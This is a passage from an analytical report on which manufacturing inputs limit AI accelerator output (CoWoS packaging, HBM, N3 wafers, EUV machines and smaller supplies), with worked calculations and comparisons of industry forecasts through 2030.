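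Servers can move data that a model doesn't need immediately to slower memory, such as the CPU's DRAM or solid-state drives, and memory makers are developing products for this. But the CPU's DRAM comes from the same factories as HBM. DRAM with cells stacked in three dimensions could greatly increase the bits per wafer, but Patel doesn't expect it until around the end of the decade, and existing plants would need extensive retooling.

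### Moving DRAM lines to HBM

Memory makers can also give HBM a larger share of their wafers, and TrendForce's forecast of nearly 30% in 2027 assumes that they will. But a wafer yields only a third to a quarter as many bits of HBM as of ordinary memory. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free 27.7 billion gigabits of ordinary memory, equal to nearly 80% of this year's HBM demand. If the same wafers were used for HBM, they would meet only 20–27% of that demand. In Chiam and colleagues' base case, where shipments fall by 10–15%, the freed wafers would meet 8–16%.

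Memory makers also have less reason than before to switch wafers to HBM. In the first quarter of 2026, server DDR5 overtook HBM in revenue per wafer, according to TrendForce figures in The Tribune. HBM buyers now have to pay enough to draw wafers back from DDR5, which helps explain the price rises for 2027.

If the three makers sent every DRAM wafer to HBM, HBM output would be about 4.3 times its 2026 level. But Rubin systems also need ordinary DRAM for their CPUs. If all the wafers went to such systems, HBM could use at most 53–60% of them, and HBM output would be 2.3–2.6 times its 2026 level. That would leave no memory for phones, PCs or other servers. Further growth would have to come from new factories, denser dies, better yields or less memory per accelerator.

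## Finding which input runs out first

The binding input is the one that allows the fewest accelerators. To find it, divide the supply of each input that AI can get by that input's coefficient. The smallest result is the possible output:

possible output = smallest of (supply available to AI ÷ input coefficient)

The supply available to AI is what remains after other buyers take their share. Their purchases greatly reduce the logic wafers available, because phone and PC chips need the same production lines, but have little effect on HBM and CoWoS, which few other products used in 2025.

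### A worked example for 2025

TSMC had capacity for about 645,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025. The memory makers sold about $35 billion of HBM, or about 2.6 billion gigabytes at $13.50 per gigabyte, the middle of the price range. Foundries made about 2.4 million N5-class wafers. Suppose AI chip designers could have secured a quarter of those, or 600,000. The table shows how many accelerators each input would have supported if every designer had made the same product.

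| Product | CoWoS limit | HBM limit | Logic limit | Possible output | In H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 18 million | 32 million | 26 million | 18 million (CoWoS binds) | 18 million |
| B200 | 9.3 million | 13.1 million | 12.8 million | 9.3 million (CoWoS binds) | 23 million |
| B300 | 9.3 million | 8.8 million | 12.8 million | 8.8 million (HBM binds) | 22 million |

The B200 and B300 need the same amount of logic and packaging, so the B300's larger memory alone makes HBM run out first. For a mix of products, the coefficient is the weighted average. With equal numbers of B200s and B300s, the HBM limit is 10.5 million and CoWoS still runs out first. HBM runs out first once B300s make up about 80% of the total.

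The B300 result is close. At $12 per gigabyte, the same $35 billion buys enough memory for 9.8 million B300s, and CoWoS runs out first again. When two limits are within 10% of each other, it is safer to treat both inputs as scarce.

The second-lowest limit also matters, because it caps the gain from expanding the binding input. If TSMC had doubled its CoWoS capacity in the B200 case, output would have risen by only 37%, to 12.8 million, before logic ran out. The logic limit depends on the assumption that AI designers could get a quarter of N5 wafers. If they had secured only 15%, logic would have been the binding input for both Blackwell chips.

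### How Epoch AI measured each input's use

Chip counts alone don't show which input limits production, as Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* points out. Epoch AI therefore estimated how much of each input Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025.

The study starts from quarterly chip sales, which Epoch AI derives from company revenue, then assigns each chip's inputs to the quarter in which factories used them. Epoch AI assumes a lag of 10 weeks for logic, counted from the finished wafer, and 8 weeks for CoWoS and HBM. The study therefore assigns about 77% of the logic in a quarter's sales to the previous quarter, along with two-thirds of the packaging and memory.

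Sales also miss chips that companies have built but not yet sold. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, and Epoch AI attributes 70–80% of it to GPUs. It divides the value by the production cost per chip, because companies record inventory at cost. The inputs already used depend on how far production had got:

- Raw materials, worth $3.8 billion, had used mainly HBM, which Epoch AI puts at about half of the GPU share.
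- Unfinished chips, worth $8.8 billion, had all used logic wafers. Epoch AI assumes that about 70% had also used HBM and packaging.
- Finished products, also worth $8.8 billion, had used all three inputs.

Reuters reported that the finished products included about 700,000 H200s. Epoch AI spreads their production over all of 2025 so that they don't inflate the last quarter. It also adds back chips that export controls had blocked from sale. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s, which comes to 600,000–700,000 chips at production cost. Outside estimates of the blocked H20s gave the same range, which supports the cost model.

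Epoch AI uses different methods for the other designers. AMD's results for early 2026 already cover most of the chips that were unfinished at the end of 2025, so Epoch AI adds only unsold finished chips and spare memory. Google and Amazon leave manufacturing inventory with outside partners, so Epoch AI projects their first-quarter 2026 volumes. It estimates about 440,000 TPUs from Broadcom's revenue guidance and about 390,000 Trainium2 chips from Amazon's growth during 2025.

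Almost every number in this chain is uncertain, so Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation with yields, prices and other values drawn at random from plausible ranges. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI runs the calculation 10,000 times and takes a 90% interval from the results. In an earlier, shorter account of the study, Epoch AI says it draws each value independently. That would make the interval too narrow if errors tend to occur together, for example if yields were worse than assumed for all Blackwell chips at once.

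### From packaging to memory

In 2025, the four designers used about 87% of CoWoS capacity, 90% of HBM and 10% of advanced logic wafers. In 2024, they used about 66% of HBM and 7% of advanced logic wafers. The quarterly figures show when each input was tightest.

| Share used by the four designers | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS | 98% | 99% | 83% | 86% | 84% |
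| HBM | 64% | about 85% | no figure | 92% | 97% |

Packaging limited AI chip production around the turn of the year. TSMC then quickly expanded its CoWoS packaging capacity, while the B300 and other new chips needed more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so HBM became the limit in the second half of 2025.

Chinese buyers were stockpiling HBM in late 2024, so the four designers' 64% share doesn't mean that a third of the supply was idle. The designers' use left about $2.65 billion of HBM unaccounted for that quarter, and Epoch AI estimates that Samsung's December shipments to Chinese stockpilers alone were worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. In the next quarter, the unaccounted amount fell to about $940 million and the designers' share rose by about 21 percentage points. Most of that rise came from the loss of Chinese demand, since the designers' HBM use rose by only about 15% in dollars.

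Epoch AI has published slightly different annual results. The shorter account gives about 12% for logic and over 90% for both CoWoS and HBM, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives about 11% for logic. The 87%, 90% and 10% figures come from the current methodology and are the ones to use. The logic figure changed mostly because the supply estimate changed. The shorter account uses a longer lag, so it compares demand with an earlier period, when factories made only 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. Its 12% is about 400,000 wafers, close to the 380,000 that make up 10% of the newer 3.8 million total.

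Outside estimates agree fairly well with Epoch AI's results. JP Morgan puts Nvidia's CoWoS use in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, compared with Epoch AI's 187,000. TrendForce puts Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68%, AMD's at 10%, Google's at 9% and Amazon's at 8%, while Epoch AI's figures are 69%, 7%, 8% and 6%. Some other checks are less independent, because Epoch AI compares its CoWoS shares with SemiWiki's and also relies on SemiWiki for total capacity.

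The most striking figures, those for CoWoS in the first quarter of 2025 and HBM in the last, are also the weakest, and Epoch AI warns that both are sensitive to its timing assumptions. In many simulations of the first quarter, the four designers use more CoWoS than existed. The 97% for HBM may be too high because Nvidia's accounts close in late January, so some of the inventory counted for 2025 used memory in 2026. It may also be too low because the study excludes any HBM held in stock for Google and Amazon. The annual totals are more reliable, and Epoch AI puts the probability that estimated demand exceeds supply for 2025 as a whole at about 5% for HBM and close to zero for CoWoS.

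Other limits affect the whole study. Errors in Epoch AI's chip counts and yields carry over into every share. Companies also don't disclose how much of their inventory is AI chips, and Epoch AI's range for AMD runs from 15% to 70%.

### Why 10% of logic was not a small share

AI's share of advanced logic use doesn't show how much capacity was spare. Even if AI used only a tenth in 2025, accelerator output could not necessarily have grown tenfold before wafers ran out, because phones, PCs and other products were using most of the rest. Epoch AI calls logic a "softer constraint" for this period because AI companies could outbid the makers of those products instead of waiting for new fabs.

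On TSMC's October 2025 earnings call, management was already describing capacity for both AI chip production and packaging as tight, according to a summary by VectorShift. A month later, chief executive C.C. Wei said that advanced-node capacity was about three times short of what major customers planned to use, Nenni reported in *TSMC says advanced‑node capacity falls ‘about three times short’ of AI demand*. Wei was giving an awards speech and didn't specify the nodes, so the number is too imprecise to use in a calculation. Customers' plans can also exceed what they would buy.

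The 10% figure also combines two nodes, and a finished design can't switch between them. Most accelerators in 2025 used N5-class wafers. If all 380,000 wafers they needed had come from N3 instead, that would have taken about 27% of that year's N3 output, and twice as many wafers would have taken more than half.

Most of the large designers made that move to N3 in 2026. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and its successors, and Amazon's Trainium3 all use N3. AMD had already moved with the MI350X. Phone and PC makers were still using N3 because most of their high-end processors had not yet moved fully to N2, according to TrendForce research in SemiMedia's *AI demand keeps 3nm and CoWoS capacity tight through 2027* (2026).

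TSMC's revenue mix shifted quickly from N5 toward N3 in 2026. In the first quarter, N3 brought in 25% of wafer revenue and N5 36%, according to the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). By the third quarter, N3 had overtaken N5, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026).

Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will use just under 60% of N3 output in 2026. Their figure includes server CPUs and networking chips, which Epoch AI's study leaves out, so part of the apparent jump from 10% comes from counting more products. They argue that TSMC reacted late to the AI boom, which began in late 2022, because its capital spending didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025. They expected N3 lines to run at more than 100% of rated capacity in the second half of 2026. In June, Sohail (2026) reported in *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained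 For AI Customers* that output of up to 175,000 wafers a month was still too little for AI demand.

This did not show in the cost of the parts, since a cheap part can still limit production of an expensive product. According to Epoch AI, logic dies stayed at about 13–14% of what the four designers spent on chip components from early 2024 to late 2025, while memory rose from 52% to 63%.

### Three tight inputs in 2026

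Analysts disagree about which input limited AI chip production in 2026. Chiam and colleagues say it was logic, and describe packaging as "tight but easing" and memory as the likely next constraint. TrendForce names both N3-to-N2 wafers and advanced packaging, and expects the packaging shortage to ease slightly in 2027. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* argues that the constraint moved from packaging to HBM. It says that Nvidia approved three HBM4 suppliers in June, but that early estimates still put SK Hynix's share of the supply for Rubin at 60–70%.

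Under the smallest-ratio rule, these views seem compatible. If TSMC averages 160,000 N3 wafers a month in 2026 and AI gets just under 60% of them, AI would have about 1.1 million for the year. A million Rubins with their companion chips need about 156,000 N3 wafers, so there would be enough for about 7 million Rubins. The year's HBM would be enough for about 15 million packages with 288 GB each. After building 7 million Rubins, Nvidia could use the remaining memory for 8 million B300s, which need N5 wafers instead of N3.

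In this simplified case, N3 limits the number of Rubins and HBM limits the total number of accelerators. Packaging is also close to its limit, since the 15 million packages would need 1.1 to 1.4 million CoWoS wafers, depending on Rubin's interposer size, and supply is about 1.3 million. In practice, Google, Amazon and AMD also need N3 wafers and HBM, so Nvidia can't have all of either.

Which input runs out first also depends on whether we count the companion chips. If we count only Rubin's own dies, at about 56,000 wafers per million packages, N3 would support 20 million Rubins, and HBM or packaging would run out first. Anyone who claims that N3 is the bottleneck should therefore say which chips they counted.

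Packaging capacity also depends on logic capacity, because TSMC plans CoWoS around the N3 wafers it expects to have. Chiam and colleagues see no point in building packaging lines without the dies to fill them. If TSMC finds more N3 wafers than it planned for, packaging can quickly run short again. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that all three were still in short supply. Tom's Hardware later reported that TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20% and advanced wafer prices by 5–10% for 2027. TSMC hasn't confirmed the CoWoS increase, but it would be hard to explain if packaging were in surplus.

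### Checking each year of a scenario separately

The input that ran out first changed from CoWoS to HBM within 2025, and N3 became a third limit in 2026. A check that looks for the bottleneck only in a scenario's first year can therefore be badly wrong about later years. For example, a forecaster who considered only CoWoS in 2026 would calculate that 1.3 million wafers were enough for about 16 million Rubins. N3 capacity would support fewer than half that many once companion chips are included.

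TSMC is adding N3 fabs in 2027 and 2028, and phone makers and chip designers are moving products to N2, so it would also be a mistake to assume that the N3 shortage will last until 2030. By then the limit may be further upstream, for instance in the supply of EUV machines.

A multi-year check should repeat the calculation for each year, using the products companies will be making then and the supply available to AI at the right node. It should also give the second-lowest limit, because if a scenario assumes that a company solves the HBM shortage by paying for new memory plants, output could rise only to that limit.

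## Upstream inputs that scenario checks leave out

Logic, packaging and memory plants buy their machines and materials from other companies, and a shortage at one supplier can limit the supply of several inputs at once. The clearest example is the EUV machine, which is needed for every N5, N3 and N2 wafer and for the newest DRAM wafers. Patel expects EUV machines to become the main limit on AI chips in 2028 or 2029, because packaging lines, power plants and data centres are simpler to build.

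### From a gigawatt to EUV machines

Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin systems needs 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 N5 wafers and about 170,000 DRAM wafers.

An EUV machine prints one layer of the circuit on a whole wafer in each pass. An N3 wafer has about 70 patterned layers, and about 20 of them need EUV. Patel doesn't give separate figures for N5 and DRAM, but his total implies an average of about five passes per wafer.

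| Wafers for 1 GW of Rubin systems | Number | EUV passes per wafer | EUV passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 | 55,000 | about 20 | 1.1 million |
| N5 and DRAM | 176,000 | about 5 | 0.9 million |
| Total | 231,000 | | 2 million |

He assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. Each machine then makes about 590,000 passes a year, so a gigawatt needs 3.4 machines, which he rounds to 3.5. Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt costs about $50 billion. AI companies could therefore pay several times the current price for EUV machines with little effect on the cost of a data centre.

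Chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines in early 2026. Patel adds 70 for that year and 80 for the next, rising to 100 in 2030, and arrives at about 700 by the end of the decade. Dividing 700 by 3.5 gives a ceiling of 200 GW of new AI capacity a year. (Europe 2031 uses an EUV ceiling of its own.)

The same calculation works for any year:

gigawatts a year = machines × passes per machine × AI's share ÷ passes per gigawatt

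How much computing power a ceiling in gigawatts allows depends on the chip. If each Rubin accounts for 2.8 kilowatts of site power, a gigawatt can power about 357,000 of them, or 2.1 to 2.9 million H100e. At that rate, 200 GW is 430 to 590 million H100e a year. Later chips should provide more computing power from the same number of EUV passes.

Patel's interviewer asked whether the ceiling leaves room for Sam Altman's goal of a gigawatt a week in 2030. Patel thinks it does, since 52 GW a year is about a quarter of the 200 GW ceiling. But he also says that Anthropic and Google probably each want about as much as OpenAI, and that Elon Musk wants 100 GW a year. These goals add up to about 256 GW a year, which exceeds the ceiling even if no manufacturing capacity goes to phones.

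### Passes per gigawatt

The memory coefficients for Rubin give a total of 174,000 to 199,000 DRAM wafers, slightly above Patel's 170,000. HBM for 357,000 Rubins takes about 106,000 wafers at 1,000 GB per wafer, and the ordinary DRAM for their CPUs takes another 68,000 to 93,000. Rubin probably draws more than 2.8 kilowatts, which would bring the total closer to Patel's.

The number of EUV passes per wafer will probably rise. New generations of logic chips have more EUV layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*, and DRAM makers used more EUV in 2025, according to ASML's *Strategic report*. Going from 20 passes to 25 on each logic wafer would raise total passes per gigawatt by about 14%, and one more pass on each DRAM wafer would add 8.5%.

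High-NA, ASML's next generation of EUV machine, prints finer details, so it can reduce the number of exposures a chip needs. Intel found that it could replace three exposures with one, according to Malik in *The Future Of EUV*. But TSMC plans to bring High-NA into volume production only around 2030, so it can't save many exposures before then.

### How fast the machines really work

Patel's 75 wafers an hour is far below ASML's specifications, which are 230 an hour for the current model and 260 for the version due in 2027. But these ratings come from a standard test with a moderate dose of light. Some layers need more light and take longer, and in a working fab the machine also has to wait for other steps.

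ASML's own figures imply a much lower rate than Patel's 67.5 wafers an hour, which already allows for downtime. Slides by Maas, Lercel and colleagues (2023), in *EUV Industrialization*, give the total number of wafers exposed as about 59 million by the end of 2021 and 111 million a year later. The number of machines shipped rose from 127 to 181 over the same period. An average of about 150 machines therefore exposed 52 million wafers in 2022, or 345,000 each, which is about 39 an hour when spread over every hour of the year.

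An older SemiWiki analysis, based on a hypothetical production plan, similarly concluded that EUV machines either stand idle more than 60% of the time or average fewer than 40 wafers an hour.

But the machines of 2022 were rated at only 112 to 160 wafers an hour. If the average was about 140, they ran at 28% of their rated speed. At 28%, machines rated at 230 would expose about 65 wafers an hour, which is close to Patel's number. So his assumption is much too high for the 2022 fleet but reasonable for 2030, when most machines will be new or upgraded. Some machines were already close to it in 2022, when 51 of them exposed more than 500,000 wafers each.

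The assumed uptime of 90% also seems fair. AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* gives an average of about 75% for ASML's EUV machines in 2019. Chen's *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE* reports availability of 75% to 95% by mid-2021.

### How many machines there will be

ASML had shipped 190 machines of its main EUV models by March 2023. If it then shipped 44 a year, as it did in 2025, the total reached about 310 by the end of 2025. Patel's figure of 250 to 300 is slightly lower, which seems right if a few early machines have been retired or are used only for research.

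Patel's forecast that ASML would need until 2030 to reach 100 new machines a year is already out of date. ASML expects to ship about 65 in 2026, plans 30% more capacity in 2027 and aims to add another 30% in 2028 (*Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Tom's Hardware calculates that this means about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028 (*ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). ASML says that even 110 won't meet demand in 2028, and it is looking for ways to build more.

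If chipmakers started with 300 machines and ASML's output stayed at 110 a year after 2028, they would have 670 machines at the end of 2029 and 780 at the end of 2030. Only the 670 could run for all of 2030. ASML takes each machine apart for shipping, and reassembling and testing it at the customer's fab takes many months. Patel's figure of 700 counts machines at the end of 2030, so it overstates how many are available during that year, but ASML's higher output plans almost make up the difference.

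The plans could slip. In 2023, Maas and colleagues gave ASML's target as 90 machines a year by 2025 or 2026. The actual number in 2025 was less than half of that, probably in large part because chipmakers ordered less than ASML had expected. Lack of orders is not a problem now, since ASML is taking orders for 2028 and some customers want to place them for 2029 and 2030.

### What holds ASML back

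The four main parts of an EUV machine are the light source, the optics, the stage that moves the wafer, and the stage that moves the reticle (the plate with the circuit pattern). ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the source in San Diego. Zeiss SMT, the chip-equipment division of the German company Zeiss, makes the optics.

ASML says in its annual report that Zeiss SMT's capacity limits how many machines ASML can produce, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026). Zeiss is the sole supplier of the optical columns and builds them at only two sites. The mirrors take months to make, and Patel thinks that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss have the necessary skills. Zeiss rejects the idea that it will be a bottleneck, and one of its executives told Bloomberg that it could expand further if needed (van Gerven, 2026, *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck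 concerns*).

ASML wants to cut the time it takes to build a machine from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16. It is also shortening its tests and turning research cleanrooms over to production, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. These changes help only if the mirrors arrive on time.

A brighter light source gets around the problem by letting each machine expose more wafers with the same set of mirrors. The source hits droplets of molten tin with a laser until they give off EUV light. ASML's first prototype, in 2010, produced one watt. ASML has since demonstrated 1,000 watts, which should allow about 330 wafers an hour by 2031, according to a summary of the first-quarter results from ASML (2026). That is too late for most scenarios that end in 2030, but chipmakers can already buy smaller upgrades for the machines they own. These upgrades were the main reason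 ASML's revenue from installed machines was €400 million above its forecast in the third quarter of 2026.

Patel argued in March that ASML and its suppliers were expanding too slowly because they didn't expect as much AI demand as he did. ASML has since raised its plans, which weakens that explanation. Expansion is still slowed by the long training that specialists need and the months of work that go into each mirror.

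### Why Enverus expects 25 gigawatts

Enverus, which sells data and analysis to the energy industry, also based its forecast of AI chip output on EUV machines, but its result is an eighth of Patel's. *The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026) gives a base case in which production grows from 1.2 GW in 2023 to 25 GW in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35 GW. Enverus sells the full study to subscribers, and the public summary omits the assumed number of machines or passes per gigawatt.

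Most of the difference comes from AI's share of EUV machines. Patel's 200 GW is a technical ceiling that assumes every machine goes to AI, which he says won't happen. Enverus estimates that AI used 20–25% of all EUV passes in 2025 and forecasts that it will use about 30% in 2030, with most of the growth coming from new machines. Applying 30% to Patel's ceiling gives 60 GW.

Much of the remaining difference may come from what the gigawatts measure. Patel counts the power of the whole data centre, while Haubert writes of gigawatts of chip production, which could mean the power of the chips alone. Haubert's figure for 2023, 1.2 GW, suggests that it does. At 0.7 kilowatts per chip, 1.2 GW is about 1.7 million H100s, or fewer than 0.9 million if the figure includes the rest of the site. Extending Epoch AI's growth trend backwards from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 puts the world's stock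 at about 3 million at the end of 2023. Nvidia first sold the H100 in volume that year, so 1.7 million is the more plausible output. If the figures do cover only the chips, Enverus's 25 GW corresponds to about 50 GW of data centres, which is not far from 60.

If Enverus did mean whole data centres, its forecast would be hard to defend. Patel estimates that the United States alone is adding about 20 GW in 2026. Enverus would then be predicting almost no growth over the following four years.

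The table shows how much the result changes with each assumption. All rows use 2 million passes per gigawatt, where gigawatts measure the power of the whole site.

| Case for 2030 | Machines | Passes per machine | AI's share | GW a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's ceiling | 700 | 590,000 | 100% | about 200 |
| Patel's ceiling with Enverus's share | 700 | 590,000 | 30% | about 60 |
| The same, at the working speed of 2022 | 700 | 345,000 | 30% | about 36 |
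| ASML's current plans, Enverus's share | 670 | 570,000 | 30% | about 57 |
| ASML's current plans, half for AI | 670 | 570,000 | 50% | about 95 |

AI's share is the least certain of these numbers, and 30% looks low. SemiAnalysis expects AI to take 86% of N3 output as early as 2027, and memory makers are moving more wafers to HBM. But phones will still need most of the early N2 wafers, and ordinary DRAM also uses EUV. For 2030, a range of 60 to 100 GW a year seems a better guide than either 25 or 200. If a scenario needs more than 100 GW, its author should say which other products would get less EUV capacity. At 60 GW for the whole industry, Altman's 52 GW would leave 8 GW for everyone else.

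### Substrates, bonders, testers and other small inputs

Many cheaper inputs could also delay production. By May 2026, the CoWoS shortage had spread to packaging equipment, substrates and key raw materials, according to TrendForce research reported by SemiMedia. As packages grow, each one uses more material, which worsens the shortages. Few suppliers publish their capacity in units that convert into accelerators, so forecasters often have to judge an input by the structure of its market.

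**Glass cloth** reinforces the core of the substrate. Large packages need a special glass that hardly expands when heated, because otherwise the substrate warps. The Japanese company Nitto Boseki, or Nittobo, makes most of this cloth. Supply became tight in 2025, and phone chips need the cloth too. A producer has to build furnaces to expand, and customers have to test cloth from any new supplier before using it. The whole process will probably take closer to two years than one.

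**ABF**, short for Ajinomoto Build-up Film, insulates the layers of wiring in the substrate. Nearly all of it comes from Ajinomoto, a food company. Malik mentions the film as one of the unexpected bottlenecks of the AI build-out. Demand for it can grow much faster than the number of packages, because a substrate with twice the area and one and a half times as many layers needs three times as much film. Several companies, including Ibiden and Unimicron, make the substrates, but a new plant takes years to build and qualify.

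**Bonding machines** use heat and pressure to join the DRAM dies in an HBM stack. Hanmi Semiconductor in South Korea is the leading supplier, and SK Hynix began ordering from a second Korean supplier, Hanwha Semitech, in 2025. Each die in a stack has to be bonded once, so the number of machines needed depends on the number of dies. Moving from 12-high to 8-high stacks doesn't reduce the bonding work for a given number of dies.

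**Test equipment** for advanced chips comes mostly from Advantest in Japan and Teradyne in the United States. Longer tests can cause a shortage of testers even if chip output grows slowly. If the reported test times for Blackwell and Rubin are right, testing two million Rubins could take about four times as many tester hours as testing a million Blackwells. Manufacturers can build more testers within months, and chip designers can shorten the tests at the risk of letting more faulty chips through.

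**Lasers and optical parts** connect racks of accelerators to each other. The lasers use indium phosphide, a material that ordinary chip factories don't process, and only a few companies, such as Lumentum and Coherent, make them in large numbers. Demand exceeded supply in 2025. Copper cables can replace optical links over short distances but not across a large data centre. A laser shortage could keep accelerators from working together in one training run, though it wouldn't stop companies from making them.

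**Gases and chemicals** include neon for the lasers in older lithography machines, helium for cooling, and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that goes on a wafer before each exposure. A handful of Japanese companies make most photoresist. For gases, a sudden loss of supply, such as from a war, is usually a much greater danger than growth in AI demand.

### Which inputs to include

A check can't cover thousands of materials, so it should include an upstream input only if few companies make it, no substitute is ready, and expanding production takes longer than the time left before the year in question. The entries below are rough judgements about each market.

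| Input | Few suppliers | No ready substitute | Slow to expand | Include it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines and optics | Yes | Yes | Yes, several years | Yes, especially after 2027 |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | Yes | Mostly | Yes, about two years | Yes, through 2027 |
| ABF | Yes | Yes | Partly | If package sizes grow quickly |
| Substrates | No | Yes | Yes | Only with evidence of a shortage |
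| HBM bonding machines | Partly | No | No | No |
| Test equipment | Yes | Partly | No | Only if test times jump |
| Lasers for optical links | Partly | Over long distances | Partly | For large training clusters |
| Gases and chemicals | Varies | Varies | Varies | Only after a disruption |

The third condition depends on the scenario. Glass cloth could limit accelerators in 2027, but by 2030 its producers will have had time to build several furnaces. There are enough EUV machines for now, but they become a tighter limit as AI output grows.

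A common reply is that shortages like these rarely last, because high prices bring in new supply or engineers find a way around them. Patel's interviewer pointed out that many people expected the power grid to hold back AI, but companies installed gas turbines at their data centres. Chip production also continued after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shut down two companies that purified around half of the neon used in chipmaking. Neon prices rose sharply, but chipmakers drew on their stocks, recycled gas and found other suppliers.

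The small inputs are also cheap compared with the accelerator. AI companies could pay ten times the normal price for glass cloth and still make a profit, so they would get it before phone makers. A shortage of a shared input therefore tends to affect other products first, as the memory shortage did.

The reply fails for Zeiss's optics. For years, ASML has been willing to pay for more capacity. It agreed to lend Zeiss SMT up to €1 billion in 2021 and up to another €1 billion in 2024, and its loans for new plant have been interest-free since 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, Zeiss SMT owed ASML €1.91 billion by the end of 2025 and had also received €1.19 billion in advance payments. Even so, the first building of the expansion in Oberkochen opened only in 2026, four years after construction began. No other company can make the mirrors, so higher prices can't bring in a second supplier.

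Even a shortage of a few months can matter to a fast scenario. If output grows 2.5-fold a year, a six-month delay leaves it 37% lower on any given date. A problem that the industry solves by summer 2028 is still serious for a scenario that ends in December 2027.

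## How fast chip manufacturing capacity has grown

The easiest way to judge a required growth rate is to compare it with the fastest rate that manufacturers have already sustained. World wafer capacity grows by less than 10% a year, while TSMC's CoWoS capacity has roughly doubled every year since 2023, so the result of a check depends heavily on which input's growth rate is used.

The rates below are yearly growth factors, so 1.07 means growth of 7% a year. This section lists one-year peaks separately from averages over several years, because a new production line can triple its output in one year and never grow nearly that fast again.

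### Wafers and new nodes

SEMI (2025), the chip supply chain's trade association, expects world capacity for 300 mm wafers to grow by 7% a year from the end of 2024 to 2028, when it would reach 11.1 million wafers a month. Capacity at 7 nm and below would grow by 14% a year, from 850,000 wafers a month to 1.4 million. The AI boom has barely changed the forecast for total 300 mm capacity. Two years earlier, SEMI (2023) forecast 9.6 million wafers a month for 2026, and the newer growth rate implies about 9.7 million at the end of that year.

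TSMC's total capacity has grown at a similar pace. According to its annual reports, capacity grew 10% in 2017, 8% in 2018 and 2% in 2019 (TSMC), then 4–6% in 2020, with another 4–6% planned for 2021 (TSMC). Including the planned growth, the average is about 6% a year.

TSMC's combined capacity at advanced nodes has grown much faster. Capacity from N16 to N5 rose by 28% a year from 2016 to 2020, according to SemiWiki. Capacity at 7 nm and below rose by more than 25% a year from 2020 to 2024, according to TrendForce's report on a TSMC forum. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC expects combined N3 and N5 capacity to grow by 25% a year from 2022 to 2027. These figures are close despite covering different nodes and periods, so 25% to 28% a year is the most dependable growth estimate for advanced logic.

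Capacity at a single node grows even faster, but only for a year or two. N7 capacity grew 3.5-fold in just over two years from 2018, and N3 capacity more than tripled in 2024. AnandTech's *TSMC Manufacturing Update* reports TSMC's 2021 forecast that N5 capacity would double that year, grow 75% in 2022 and reach four times the 2020 level in 2023, which implies growth of about 14% in the final year. A node's first year has no meaningful growth factor because capacity starts from zero.

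### Packaging and memory

Outside estimates of TSMC's year-end CoWoS capacity, taken at their midpoints, imply growth by a factor of 2.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in both 2025 and 2026, an average of 2.1 a year. The supply-chain figures in 东方财富网 show a similar slowdown, from a factor of about 2.3 in 2025 to 1.9 in 2026 and 1.5 in 2027 if TSMC only just meets its target.

HBM has a shorter and messier record. Dean cites reports that production lines expanded 2.5-fold in 2024. HBM revenue grew by a factor of about 1.9 in 2025, and the estimates for 2026 imply 1.5 to 1.9 times as many gigabytes. The average is growth by a factor of about 2.0 a year. This is a rough guide, because it mixes production lines, dollars and gigabytes, and the dollar figure includes changes in price.

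Ordinary memory capacity is growing far more slowly. EMSNow's *AI-driven Demand for HBM, DDR5 and Data Storage Lifts Memory Investment Outlook* gives SEMI's forecast that 300 mm memory capacity, which covers DRAM and flash storage, will grow from 4.1 million wafers a month in 2026 to 4.2 million in 2027. DRAM output can grow faster in bits than in wafers because newer dies store more. SK Hynix's DRAM shipments rose 10% in the third quarter of 2026, but one quarter is too short to establish a sustained rate.

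| Capacity | Best single year | Average over several years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, all 300 mm wafers | no figure | 1.07 (2024–28, forecast) | SEMI |
| World, 7 nm and below | 1.18 (2026, forecast) | 1.14 (2024–28, forecast) | SEMI |
| World, memory wafers | 1.02 (2027, forecast) | no figure | EMSNow |
| TSMC, all wafers | 1.10 (2017) | 1.06 (2016–21) | TSMC |
| TSMC, N16 to N5 | no figure | 1.28 (2016–20) | SemiWiki |
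| TSMC, N7 | about 2.9 (2019) | about 1.9 (2018–20) | SemiWiki |
| TSMC, N5 | 2.0 (2021, planned) | 1.6 (2020–23, planned) | AnandTech |
| TSMC, N3 | over 3 (2024) | no figure | TrendForce |
| TSMC, CoWoS | 2.6 (2024) | 2.1 (2023–26) | Outside estimates |
| HBM | 2.5 (2024) | about 2.0 (2023–26, rough) | Dean, Epoch AI and others |

The one-year figure for N7 is calculated. Wccftech's *TSMC Talks 5nm, 3nm & 12 HBM Stacks In One Package* gives growth of only 22.7% in 2020, so most of the 3.5-fold increase must have come in 2019.

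### What TSMC announced in 2026

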